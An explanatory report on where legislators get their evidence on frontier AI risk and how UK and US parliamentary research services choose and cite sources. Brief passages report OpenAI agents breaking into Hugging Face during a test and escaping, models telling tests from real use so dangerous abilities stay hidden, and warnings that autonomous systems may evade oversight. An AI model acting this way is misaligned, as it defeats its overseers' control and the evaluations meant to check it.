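# Where legislators get their evidence on frontier AI risk, and the place of academic research

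## What counts as evidence on frontier AI risk and who produces it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Legislators who consider laws on these systems are seldom specialists, and they learn most of what they know about the dangers from parliamentary research staff, witnesses at hearings, campaigners, companies, government testing bodies and universities. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of parliaments, keeps an up-to-date list called *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025). It has entries for 68 countries, though many entries concern narrower matters such as deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people).

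### Frontier AI and its risks

General-purpose AI can perform many kinds of task, from writing text to programming, whereas older AI tools mostly did one job each. "Frontier" is a relative term, so which systems qualify changes whenever a stronger one appears. A law needs a fixed test, however, and any fixed test leaves some systems out. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require developers to maintain the ability to shut their systems down. According to Broadband Breakfast, in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would apply to a system only if the computing used to train it cost over $100 million at US cloud prices and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill would therefore not cover a model that a developer uses only internally, however capable it is.

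The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research for governments, sorts the risks into three groups. Misuse means using AI to do harm, for example through fraud, cyberattacks or making biological weapons. Malfunctions are unintended failures, ranging in severity from false answers to people losing control of a system that acts on its own. Effects on society include changes to employment and to people's ability to make their own decisions.

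Legislators start from different parts of this list. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concentrated on equality, privacy and people's right to a remedy. Its examples include software that profiles prisoners and software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause. Bengio and colleagues left bias and privacy out of their 2026 edition to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier. A committee studying harms to rights needs facts about systems already in use, many of them far from the frontier, while one studying loss of control needs facts about models that few outsiders have examined. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for members of the House of Commons, notes that researchers still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

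### Kinds of evidence

An incident report describes something that has gone wrong. On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AI tools had enabled a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. LBC reported in *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* that he inferred this from the speed and nature of the attack while investigations continued. He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. A confirmed incident shows that a kind of harm can occur. Counts of incidents are harder to interpret, because they rise both when attacks increase and when victims become more willing to report them.

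Incident reports also depend on how the law defines an incident. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report incidents within 15 days, but only those that occur outside structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. That breach began during a test, so the bill as introduced apparently would not have required OpenAI to report it.

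An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Testers give the model a set of tasks, score the results and compare them with human performance or with earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together two years of such tests by a government body in fields relevant to national security and public safety. Companies also test their own models. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. This is a much weaker finding than showing that the models would help. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than before, so a dangerous ability may stay hidden until after release.

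A controlled trial measures how AI affects people. Researchers randomly assign participants to groups, give one group the AI system or its output, and compare the results. This method suits the study of persuasion, and Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments. Researchers cannot run a full trial for the gravest risks, because no one may ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they can test only harmless steps in the process.

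Where no one can yet measure a risk, researchers ask specialists for their judgement. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to the Associated Press in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). An expert survey would put the same question to hundreds or thousands of researchers and report the spread of their answers, which would at least show whether his estimate is unusual. Opinion polls give legislators evidence about voters, not about the technology. In September 2026, for example, 64% of Americans told pollsters that AI was developing "too fast".

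A forecast gives an outcome and a date, often with a probability, so that anyone can check it afterwards. Bengio and colleagues drew on forecasting work by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and by the Forecasting Research Institute. They consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. A range that wide gives legislators reason to prepare for several cases, but little help in deciding when a law has to be ready.

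Theoretical arguments go from assumptions about how AI systems work to conclusions about systems that do not yet exist. Rough gives the familiar argument that a superintelligence (a hypothetical AI with greater intellectual capacity than humans) could threaten humanity's existence if it did not share human values. No experiment can settle this today, so a sceptic has to dispute a premise, such as the claim that superintelligence is possible or that people could not control it. Rough reports that both claims are still contested.

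Real documents mix these kinds of evidence. At the same hearing, Burnham read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute observed that companies already use AI to build their next models. The institute thought it highly uncertain whether AI could do this without people. It believed, also with much uncertainty, that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", as LBC quoted it. The companies could confirm the first claim from their own records, but the claim about oversight is a forecast supported partly by argument.

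### Who produces the evidence

Developers hold much of the primary data. They have the models before release, the training records and the logs of customer requests, and they are the first to know when something goes wrong in-house. Security analyses by AI companies, for example, are an important source on how criminals and state-associated groups use AI in real cyberattacks. The companies publish a selection of what they know, mainly in system cards, which are their own accounts of a model's tests, capabilities and risks.

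Outsiders depend on what the developers let them see. The AI Security Institute works through voluntary cooperation, and MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that this does not guarantee access to new models before release or disclosure of incidents. The developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. But according to the Society for Computers & Law in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them. Former employees described contractual restrictions and financial disincentives that can discourage staff from raising concerns. Even Burnham, whose government has its own testing institute, has to ask developers for information. Two days before his hearing, he pressed Amodei and Sir Demis Hassabis,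 the chair of Google DeepMind, on what they were seeing in their own research, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

Governments can see threats that no company or university can. Britain's security service, MI5, has drawn on its intelligence work to describe hostile actors' interest in AI for reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons. The AI Security Institute works with the national security community as well as with companies, according to Narayan (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament. A government institute can also test rival firms' models by the same methods, if the firms agree. Some did not at first, and in 2024 MPs found that the institute had been unable to get access to certain developers' models, according to Rowe in *MPs on AI*. In October 2026 the government proposed a new clause in its Cyber Security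 and Resilience Bill. The clause would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Money also limits this kind of work. The institute's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

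Think tanks are organisations outside government and universities that produce policy research and recommendations. They and other civil society groups follow many companies and bills at once, so they are well placed to notice where a proposed law would leave a gap or conflict with another. They are also free to advocate policies. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, for instance, supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers. Some groups only campaign, such as Irreplaceable, which began a seven-figure campaign in December 2026 to halt all frontier AI development. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology does much of the work of a think tank, although it is part of a university.

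University researchers usually have less access to unreleased models than government testers do, but they bring knowledge of areas AI affects, such as labour markets, law, disease and elections. They can spend years on questions that no customer needs answered. They can also criticise a developer without risking a sale or breaching an employment contract, though some receive industry funding.

### Peer review, preprints and grey literature

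How thoroughly a document has been checked is a separate question from who wrote it. In peer review, other specialists check a paper before a journal or conference publishes it. They examine the method and reasoning and recommend acceptance, changes or rejection, but they rarely repeat the experiments. The process commonly takes months. A preprint is a research paper released before peer review, in AI usually on the website arXiv. Academic research, meaning work by university researchers, includes both peer-reviewed papers and preprints.

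Grey literature consists of reports that organisations publish outside journals and academic presses, including system cards, think-tank papers and most government reports. Some of it is reviewed before publication, as when outside experts reviewed drafts of the International AI Safety Report. Work from universities is not always peer reviewed, and company scientists publish at peer-reviewed conferences. Legislators encounter all these kinds of evidence together. The summary of Rough's briefing, for example, links to an article in the journal *Science*, a foundation's position paper, OpenAI's notice about the Hugging Face breach and an essay by Amodei.

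### Three routes into a legislature

Many legislatures have a parliamentary research service whose impartial staff write briefings and answer members' questions. Examples are the House of Commons Library, where Rough works, and the US Congressional Research Service. The House of Lords Library wrote a briefing on autonomous AI and loss of control for a question to the government about MI5's warning that such systems may evade human oversight. Some parliaments commission work from outside organisations. The Inter-Parliamentary Union records that Austria's parliament commissioned a monitoring report on AI from the Institute for Technology Assessment at the Austrian Academy of Sciences.

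Members also hear evidence in person. On 13 October 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then put their evidence to current representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finished with the AI Security Institute and senior officials, according to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Six months earlier its predecessor had begun an inquiry into AI and work by hearing from two academics, Neil Lawrence and Dame Wendy Hall, according to the transcript of *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). University researchers also briefed MPs informally at an event called Evidence Week, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). Some of what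 members hear never becomes public. In September the leader of the Senate Democrats, Chuck Schumer, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on frontier AI testing, according to The Straits Times in *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

The third route is reading. Members and their personal staff read system cards, think-tank reports, news stories, academic papers and the written submissions that organisations send to inquiries. Reading leaves the least trace, because nobody keeps a list of what a member's adviser read before drafting an amendment. The routes also overlap, as when Burnham read the institute's letter aloud to a committee and so made a private document part of the oral evidence.

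### Legislators, ministers and regulators

Research on how officials use evidence covers three groups with different roles and access to information. Legislators pass laws and question the government. Ministers, or in the United States the President and the heads of departments, run the government and are informed by civil servants and intelligence agencies. Regulators apply the law to firms, can often compel them to hand over documents, and hold formal consultations that anyone may answer. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee would have ministers decide what AI risks society should accept, the AI Security Institute supply technical evidence and a separate regulator enforce the rules. Legislators have the least direct access to information of the three groups. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), for example, MPs on the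 Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the AI minister to ask for news of the escaped OpenAI agents. Findings about regulators' consultations or ministers' advisers may therefore only partly apply to a backbench MP or a member of Congress.

### The position in December 2026

Decisions on frontier AI law are close in both the UK and the United States. The UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. *This week's Tech-law round-up*, from the Society for Computers & Law, reports that on 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the country's safeguards and called for an AI bill in the next parliamentary session, but that the government did not commit itself to one in its reply to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. In the United States, eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the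 floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Democrats then won both chambers, and they take control in January without a consensus on what a law should contain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), puts their margins at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. The three proposals on frontier AI are the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test the models themselves, whereas the other two bills would leave the testing to independent verification organisations.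 If Congress chooses between these bills, it will also be choosing who produces the next generation of evidence on frontier AI.

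## How parliamentary research services choose their sources

Parliamentary research services produce little evidence of their own. Their staff, usually working to a deadline, find, check and summarise what governments, companies, think tanks and universities have published, so their working habits affect which sources legislators see.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose an MP asks the House of Commons Library for something on the dangers of AI. The researcher first asks what it is for. According to the Library's *Parliamentary Research Handbook* (2017), a guide for research officials in other parliaments, members sometimes do not know exactly what they want. A one-minute radio interview requires different material from a major speech, and an MP who already knows the subject may need only recent developments. The researcher also has to agree a deadline and find out what "as soon as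 possible" means. If time is short, the researcher offers part of the answer at once and the rest later. An answer that arrives too late is useless, so the deadline limits how much the researcher can read.

The House of Commons Library recommends starting with colleagues' work, because members often ask similar questions. Its database of past answers goes back to the 1990s, and researchers may reuse an answer as long as they do not reveal who asked. Researchers then try an ordinary internet search. If that fails, they turn to specialist sources, such as Parliament's own records, subscription databases and Google Scholar, a free search engine for academic work that also finds some grey literature. They can also phone or email experts. Researchers may therefore never see a paper on AI that does not appear in an ordinary search, especially if the answer is due that afternoon. Reusing answers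 probably has a similar effect, since a report that one researcher found useful is likely to reappear in later answers.

To choose among the results, staff apply a test called AORTA, which stands for authoritative, objective, relevant, timely and accurate:

- **Authoritative:** Who wrote this, what are their qualifications, and did editors or other specialists check it before publication?
- **Objective:** What interests or positions does the source represent, including any that its authors do not declare?
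- **Relevant:** Does it answer the member's question at the right level of detail? The Library warns that busy readers may struggle with direct quotations from highly academic work.
- **Timely:** Could something have happened since the author wrote it?
- **Accurate:** Were the methods sound, and does another source confirm the claim?

These criteria can conflict. A system card, for example, is a recent and directly relevant primary source, but the company that publishes it has a commercial interest in the model. A peer-reviewed paper on an earlier model may be more objective but out of date. AORTA has no rule for weighing one criterion against another, and the Library tells unsure staff to ask a more experienced colleague. Staff may use a weak source if there is nothing better, as long as they make the weakness clear.

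Sometimes there is no source. The Library treats this as a useful answer, because an MP who learns that no public information exists can ask a minister for it. It may be one of the most valuable things a researcher can tell an MP about frontier AI, since developers hold much of the primary data.

### Impartiality and false balance

The researcher then has to check that the selection is fair to all sides. The House of Commons Library expects a briefing to reflect at least the views of the government and the leading opposition parties. Staff should also avoid emotive language, separate fact from opinion and attribute each view to whoever holds it. But researchers who include opposing views can create a false balance if they give a minority view the same weight as a well-supported one in order to look impartial. On climate change, for example, the Library says a briefing should acknowledge the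 view of the small number of politicians who reject the scientific evidence, without giving it undue prominence.

To avoid false balance, a researcher has to know how much expert support each view has. This is difficult with frontier AI because, as Rough notes, researchers still disagree about the risks. A briefing that gives both sides of the argument about loss of control may be accurate, but it would be misleading to do the same for the better-established claim that criminals use AI in cyberattacks. The Library advises staff to draw firm conclusions where the evidence is good and the subject uncontroversial, but says they may do better to present the arguments and let members decide where the evidence is poor and the subject controversial. Much of the debate on frontier AI risk is controversial and lacks good evidence, so members can expect briefings that describe the dispute without settling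 it.

Private replies follow looser rules than published briefings. A researcher may give a member only the arguments in favour of a policy if the member wants that, though every claim still needs a factual basis or a clear source. Private replies also get a less formal review. The Library reviews published briefings in four steps: self-review, review by colleagues or outside experts, editing and proofreading. When time is short, one colleague may do most of the checking.

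Requests from several members about the same subject are a good reason to write a public briefing. Under the House of Commons Library's *Editorial policy*, the authors and the Director of Research decide what goes into a briefing, and the Library's own staff review it. The Library aims to publish briefings on all major government bills before second reading, the first debate on a bill in the Commons. It answers over 20,000 requests a year and issues about 50 new or updated publications a month (House of Commons Library, 2025). Counting the sources cited in public briefings therefore leaves out a much larger number of private answers.

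### POST and its Knowledge Exchange Unit

The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) serves both Houses of the UK Parliament and, according to its *Editorial policy*, mainly supports their select committees. It spends far longer on each briefing than the Library spends on an enquiry. POST's head, Oliver Bennett, who was also the Library handbook's lead author, writes in *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology* (2026) that POST's 13 permanent staff can produce roughly 30 major briefings a year, and that each typically takes three to six months. Before starting one, they ask whether it would help members in their work and be ready in time, whether the topic suits POST's methods, and whether the parliamentary libraries already cover it. A board of MPs, members of the Lords and outside experts then discusses the proposals.

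POST starts work on a POSTnote, its standard briefing, with a public call for contributions. It promotes the call to every university in the UK and typically keeps it open for six to eight weeks. A PhD student usually joins POST for 13 weeks to research and draft the briefing with a permanent member of staff. They spend the first three weeks settling its scope and reviewing the literature. Between weeks two and five they interview up to 15 people, who may include academics, companies, campaigners and civil servants. They finish a first draft, with a main text of up to 3,600 words, by week eight.

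Review takes up most of the remaining time. Two parliamentary colleagues first check the draft for impartiality and clarity. By week ten POST sends it to outside reviewers, who have ten working days to comment. They include the relevant government department or regulator, contributors with different perspectives and anyone the text mentions by name. Bennett and a professional editor do the final check in week 13. POST adds no conclusions or recommendations of its own.

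This process gives academics several chances to put forward evidence or correct mistakes, which a Library researcher answering an urgent question cannot offer. However, the literature review is meant to give the authors a basic understanding of the subject and help them decide whom to interview, not to find everything written on it, so the evidence they gather depends heavily on whom they choose. Paywalls matter less, because a librarian can obtain individual articles for them.

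POST also runs the Knowledge Exchange Unit, which it set up in 2018 to connect academics with Parliament. The unit sorts research that academics send in and passes it to parliamentary staff, who can ask the unit to find an academic to talk to. Bennett reports that POST helped members and staff reach outside expertise over 200 times in the first six months of 2025. POST also places eight academics, known as Thematic Research Leads, in Parliament three days a week to work on subjects that include AI.

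### The Congressional Research Service

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) answers questions and publishes reports on a larger scale. *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*, a First Branch Forecast newsletter article that argues for reforming CRS, puts the service's output for the 2024 financial year at 75,000 tailored responses, 2,500 confidential memos and about 1,000 new reports. The 1970 law that set its role lets its specialists judge whether Congress should pass a proposal and predict the results, which is a much broader remit than POST's. The article also says that the European Parliament's research service does more than CRS to reach the public: it publishes its reports, holds online briefings and has an app.

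The standards for sources resemble AORTA. In a statement last updated in 2012, the Congressional Research Service requires analysts to use primary sources where they can, double-check facts, and vet and document every source. The service told the U.S. House of Representatives (2023) in written answers that it had also moved research librarians into its research divisions so they could work more closely with analysts.

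Like the Commons Library, CRS treats private and published work differently. A September 2015 policy barred staff from confirming or denying that a confidential memo was theirs, even if a member had made it public, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2015). This makes it hard for outsiders to study the sources behind most of CRS's work.

Reports from the US Congressional Research Service (CRS) go through several layers of review before publication. In 2019 the CRS staff union listed the reviewers as peers, supervisors, division managers and a central review office. All of them work inside CRS, whereas the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology also sends its drafts to outside reviewers. The union told a House committee that CRS reviewers stopped some analysts from combining evidence into new perspectives and told them to report only what others had said.

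The dispute over neutrality at the Congressional Research Service (CRS) goes back at least to 2004, when managers issued a memo telling staff to be neutral. In R Street Institute's *The struggle between objectivity vs. neutrality continues at the Congressional Research Service*, a former analyst contrasts neutrality, or reporting that some people think one thing and some another, with objectivity, or stating what the evidence indicates. He had signed a January 2018 staff memo complaining that CRS acted on some controversial topics as "a neutral compiler of facts and opinions". This practice is close to what the Commons Library calls false balance.

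These accounts come from critics of CRS management, and CRS has had a new director since 2024. But the pressure they describe is real. In 2012 CRS withdrew a report on tax policy after some members of Congress objected to its conclusions, then reissued it with the same conclusions and some of the language softened. The law guarantees CRS complete independence in its research, as the chairman of the Committee on House Administration noted in June 2026, but CRS depends on Congress for its budget. AI policy divides both members and powerful companies, so an analyst may find it safer to list opposing views than to say which has the better evidence.

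CRS is also short of time. It has tried using AI to clear a backlog of bill summaries, but its director, Karen Donfried, told the committee that less than 3% of the results met its standards (FedScoop, 2026).

### What UK parliamentary staff told Maisuria

Official guidance describes how staff should choose sources. *How researchers in UK Parliament engage with academic research* (Maisuria, 2025) examines what they do in practice, using a survey and interviews with staff of the unit that contains the Commons Library and POST. The unit has about 80 subject specialists. In 2024, 47 people completed the anonymous online survey, and 19 gave interviews averaging 35 minutes. Maisuria estimates that participants made up about 40% of the staff who could use academic research, so that group must be larger than the 80 specialists.

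Maisuria calls this the first systematic study of how these staff use academic research. It is better at identifying obstacles than at measuring how common they are. Respondents chose to take part, and people with strong views about academic research may have been more likely to volunteer. The largest group was 14 people who worked on social policy, in the section that hosted Maisuria's fellowship. Some questions received far fewer than 47 answers. Maisuria relied on people's descriptions of their habits and did not count the sources they cited. Maisuria also has a stake in the subject, as a professor of education policy who wants Parliament to use more academic research. None of the questions concerned research on AI.

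Maisuria found four barriers, one of which was access. The Library subscribed to 27 academic periodicals, and many others were behind paywalls. Staff could ask the Library to buy a single article or borrow a book, but they made only 18 interlibrary loan requests between January and March 2025. One interviewee said that nobody would order an item while answering an enquiry. Another always cited something that readers could open for free. A third, who had a PhD, recommended asking the author for a copy, but a fourth thought this would be rude and might make academics gossip. So staff could get around most paywalls but lacked the time or confidence to do it. The interviewee with the PhD suspected that many colleagues didn't search far enough to reach a paywall.

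Even free articles could be hard to use. Interviewees complained of long sentences, technical terms and abstracts that did not mention policy. One described skimming articles of 15 to 40 pages for the one or two useful pages. Others decided from the abstract whether to read further, so they could reject a paper with useful findings because its abstract was written only for other academics.

Awareness of sources was another barrier. Among those who answered, 54% knew the academic journals in their field well or very well, while 29% knew them poorly or not at all. The 70% with a relevant degree had an advantage. To find academic research online, 54% said they used Google Scholar, 44% JSTOR (a library of journals and books) and 26% LinkedIn. One interviewee found academic work through press articles, and another looked in the bibliographies of reports commissioned by familiar charities. Mailing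 lists were little help to a researcher who already received about 20 such emails a day. Since most respondents knew their field's journals and held a relevant degree, Maisuria concludes that other factors, such as time and impartiality, must also affect whether they cite academic work.

The next barrier was relevance and timeliness. By the time a paper had passed peer review, Parliament might have turned to other issues, and staff who used an older study had to explain why it still applied. They also wanted evidence of what works, and found theoretical papers harder to use in material for MPs.

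The last barrier was the need to stay impartial. Many staff did not know individual academics or their political allegiances, and some avoided academic research for this reason. Of the 23 respondents whose approaches Maisuria reports, three would not use academics with political viewpoints, 11 would use partisan research but acknowledge the bias and balance it with opposing views, and nine would consider impartiality but did not say how. One new recruit had held back from contacting academics they already knew. Another interviewee wanted managers to explain how to use academic work, because staff each had to work it out for themselves.

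Staff felt safer using research that someone in Parliament had already looked at. Of the 31 who answered the question, 21 wanted the Knowledge Exchange Unit to forward academic work to them, and one interviewee took the unit's forwarding of a source as a sign that it was reputable. Awareness of the unit was mixed. Forwarding a paper also does not mean that anyone has checked its methods. Maisuria writes only that staff would presume a forwarded paper had met parts of the AORTA test.

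### Why think-tank reports were easier to use

Some interviewees preferred think-tank reports because they covered current issues and introduced them to the general reader. One gave an example of a current issue on which there was no academic work at all. Another went to regulators, professional bodies and think tanks first when a deadline was short, because their material came "pre-digested". Charities and campaign groups seemed to have staff whose job was to deal with Parliament and know when debates would take place, which university researchers are less likely to know.

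Think tanks also made it easier to keep a briefing impartial, because their politics were often obvious. A researcher who cites a left-wing think tank knows that the briefing also needs a view from the right. With an unfamiliar academic, the researcher may not know whether the work needs balancing, or from which side. AORTA requires the researcher to look into the author's links and funding, but an urgent enquiry does not leave time for this. Maisuria found that staff could therefore find an openly partisan report easier to use than an academic paper by someone whose politics they did not know.

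Pairing sources by political side makes a briefing easier to defend against complaints of bias, but not more accurate. Two think tanks with opposite politics may make the same mistake or ignore the same body of research. Pairing can also produce the false balance that the handbook warns against, as some interviewees recognised. One interviewee usually reported what most people in a field thought and added a sentence or two on the opposing view, which is closer to the Library's advice.

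Party labels are less useful to a researcher working on AI policy, because a group that wants to halt frontier development and a group that opposes regulation may each have supporters in several parties. To balance such groups, the researcher would need to know their positions on AI and who funds their work, so think tanks may lose some of their advantage.

### How far the barriers apply to AI research

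The paywall problem is probably smaller for AI. Many papers on frontier models are free preprints on arXiv, so a researcher can read the full text immediately and cite it without sending an MP to a paywall. But legislators also need research on AI's effects on employment, law and elections, and those fields rely more on journals, some of which charge for access. A Library researcher who covers AI and work may face similar paywalls to the people Maisuria interviewed.

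Free papers can still be hard to find. Someone who searches for "losing control of AI" might miss relevant papers on "corrigibility" (whether a system lets people correct it or shut it down) or "scheming" (whether it secretly pursues its own aims). One of Maisuria's interviewees advised academics to write abstracts in the words that a policymaker would type into Google, advice that applies at least as much to AI. Knowing the main journals is less useful in AI because many results appear as preprints and conference papers. Google Scholar can help, but the House of Commons Library warns that the version of a paper found there may not be the final one.

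Under AORTA, peer review counts towards a source's authority, but the handbook does not treat publication in a prestigious journal as proof of quality. A researcher with a new preprint on dangerous capabilities has to judge its methods without the help of peer review, perhaps within hours. One of Maisuria's interviewees found the quality of academic research in general very hard to judge quickly and was reluctant to use it without extra validation. Staff may therefore find AI papers easier to get hold of but harder to trust.

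The academic who covers AI as a Thematic Research Lead could tell Library staff whether a preprint's methods are sound, and the Knowledge Exchange Unit could find specialists on narrower questions. But the unit's main contacts are in universities, while much of the research on frontier models comes from the companies that build them. Those companies' reports are easy to find and free to read, but staff would still have to judge them on their own.

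## What legislative documents on AI cite

Maisuria asked parliamentary staff how they chose their sources. Another method is to count footnotes, which show the sources that ended up in print. A count of one committee paper on frontier AI suggests that legislators' documents on the subject cite mainly government-commissioned reports, news and company publications, and rarely peer-reviewed papers. The larger studies cover other subjects or other kinds of document, so they can only partly confirm this.

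### The sources of one committee paper

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee held a hearing on the risks of AI in May 2025. The background paper for the hearing, *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), has 113 footnotes. The first 46 cover AI in general and automated decision systems, which are simpler tools that score or rank people such as job applicants and defendants. The rest cover frontier models.

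The table sorts these 67 footnotes by kind of source. The count is this reference's own, and the sample is very small: one paper from one committee. Other legislatures may work differently. Legal writers use "id." or "supra" to cite a source again, so the table gives both the number of different sources and the number of references to them. One footnote only spells out an abbreviation and two footnotes cite two sources each, which makes 68 references to 45 sources.

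Many sources have mixed authorship, so each is classified first by the form in which the footnote cites it. A paper in a journal counts as a journal article and a paper on arXiv counts as a preprint, even if a company wrote it. Any other document goes under the organisation that published or commissioned it, so a report that academics wrote for a government counts as a government source. Opinion articles in newspapers count as news, and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counts as a think tank. "Other" contains three university web pages, a trade book and a blog post.

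| Kind of source | Different sources | References | Share of references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, or commissioned by a government | 6 | 25 | 37% |
| News | 11 | 11 | 16% |
| Company | 9 | 10 | 15% |
| Think tank or civil society | 6 | 9 | 13% |
| Preprint | 6 | 6 | 9% |
| Other | 5 | 5 | 7% |
| Journal article | 2 | 2 | 3% |
| Total | 45 | 68 | 100% |

Two reports account for 21 of the 25 government references: the first International AI Safety Report, from January 2025, and a draft report by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the California report after he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI. Academics had a large part in both. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, led the international report, and two of the working group's three leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California,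 Berkeley. The third, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, heads a think tank. If the table sorted these two reports by who led the writing, only four government references would remain and academic work would be the largest group. University researchers reached this committee mainly through reports that governments had asked them to write.

Of the 45 sources the committee's staff cited directly, only eight are research papers, six of them preprints and two journal articles. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) found that preprints made up a smaller share, 41.9%, of the research articles cited in comments to US regulators on AI, but eight papers are too few for a proper comparison.

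In the first part of the paper, the same staff used different research, citing four peer-reviewed papers and no arXiv preprints. Automated decision systems had been in use for years, so researchers had results to study. In one of the four papers, researchers tested a sepsis prediction tool that hundreds of US hospitals had adopted in 2017 and found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Researchers cannot yet do an equivalent study of a catastrophe that has not happened. The low number of journal articles on frontier models may therefore reflect what researchers can study as much as what staff choose to read.

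The kind of source also depends on the claim. The staff cite no research papers on when AI might match people at almost all mental tasks. Their sources are the personal website of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; a blog post that collects technology executives' predictions; *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters; and, for the sceptical view, a *New York Times* article.

Legislative documents rely more on research when they discuss dangerous abilities. A preprint describes a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. This was a classroom exercise, so it cannot show how much more the students learned from chatbots than they could have from a search engine. A journal article describes how researchers altered an AI drug-design system to search for toxic molecules, and it produced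 40,000 candidates in six hours. The system was a specialised tool rather than a frontier model.

When discussing remedies, the staff cite the working group's draft and companies. They quote Anthropic twice in favour of more transparency and outside testing. They also cite a survey by KPMG, which sells audits, in which 91% of business leaders called regular audits the most effective way to ensure ethical use of AI.

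### Preprints in academic work on AI policy

Staff who avoid preprints may still depend on them indirectly, because the authors of journal articles cite them too. Suh, Bang and Han (2025), in *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for papers from 2015 to 2024 that matched the words "AI" and "policy". They then checked whether each paper had at least one arXiv preprint in its reference list. The share that did rose steeply in all three regions they studied:

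| Region | 2015 | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.8% | 28.5% | 50.4% | 37.8% |
| Europe | 4.8% | 22.0% | 40.9% | 38.4% |
| South Korea | 0% | 24.7% | 44.9% | 42.2% |

The European row shows that the share of AI policy papers citing at least one preprint rose from 5% to about 40%. It doesn't show what share of all citations were preprints, because a paper with one preprint among 80 references counts the same as a paper that cites only preprints. Suh and colleagues left out official policy documents, so the figures describe what academics cite, not what legislators or their staff cite. The researchers suggest that US and South Korean officials accept preprints more readily than EU officials, but they support this with examples and did not count the sources in official documents.

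A search for "AI" and "policy" probably also picks up technical papers that have nothing to do with government, because in machine learning a "policy" is the rule by which a system chooses its next action. Technical authors cite arXiv heavily, so including these papers would push the percentages up. Some figures are also inconsistent, such as the European share for 2024, which is 38.4% in the table of results but 48.1% in the discussion. The general rise is too large for such errors to account for it, but the exact figures may be wrong.

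Suh and colleagues link the rise to the COVID-19 pandemic and the release of ChatGPT, without a statistical test. Their data only weakly support this, because the US share rose most in 2018, from 8% to 31%, before either event, and fell in 2020. *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (2026), which covers many fields and six preprint servers, found that growth in citations to preprints slowed when the pandemic began, which is also evidence against the pandemic as the cause. At the peak in 2021, nearly one in five journal articles cited a preprint. A growing share of these citations went to preprints that had not been formally published. A legislator's researcher who cites only journal articles may therefore still pass on results that no reviewer has checked.

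### What Republicans and Democrats cite

The largest study of citations in legislators' documents covers all subjects, of which AI is a tiny part. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025) examined 49,345 reports and hearing documents from US congressional committees and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear political leaning, all dated between 1995 and 2021. They matched the references to a database of 122 million scientific publications. Across US policy documents generally, the estimated share that cited any science rose from under 20% in 1995 to over 35% in 2020, when most still cited none.

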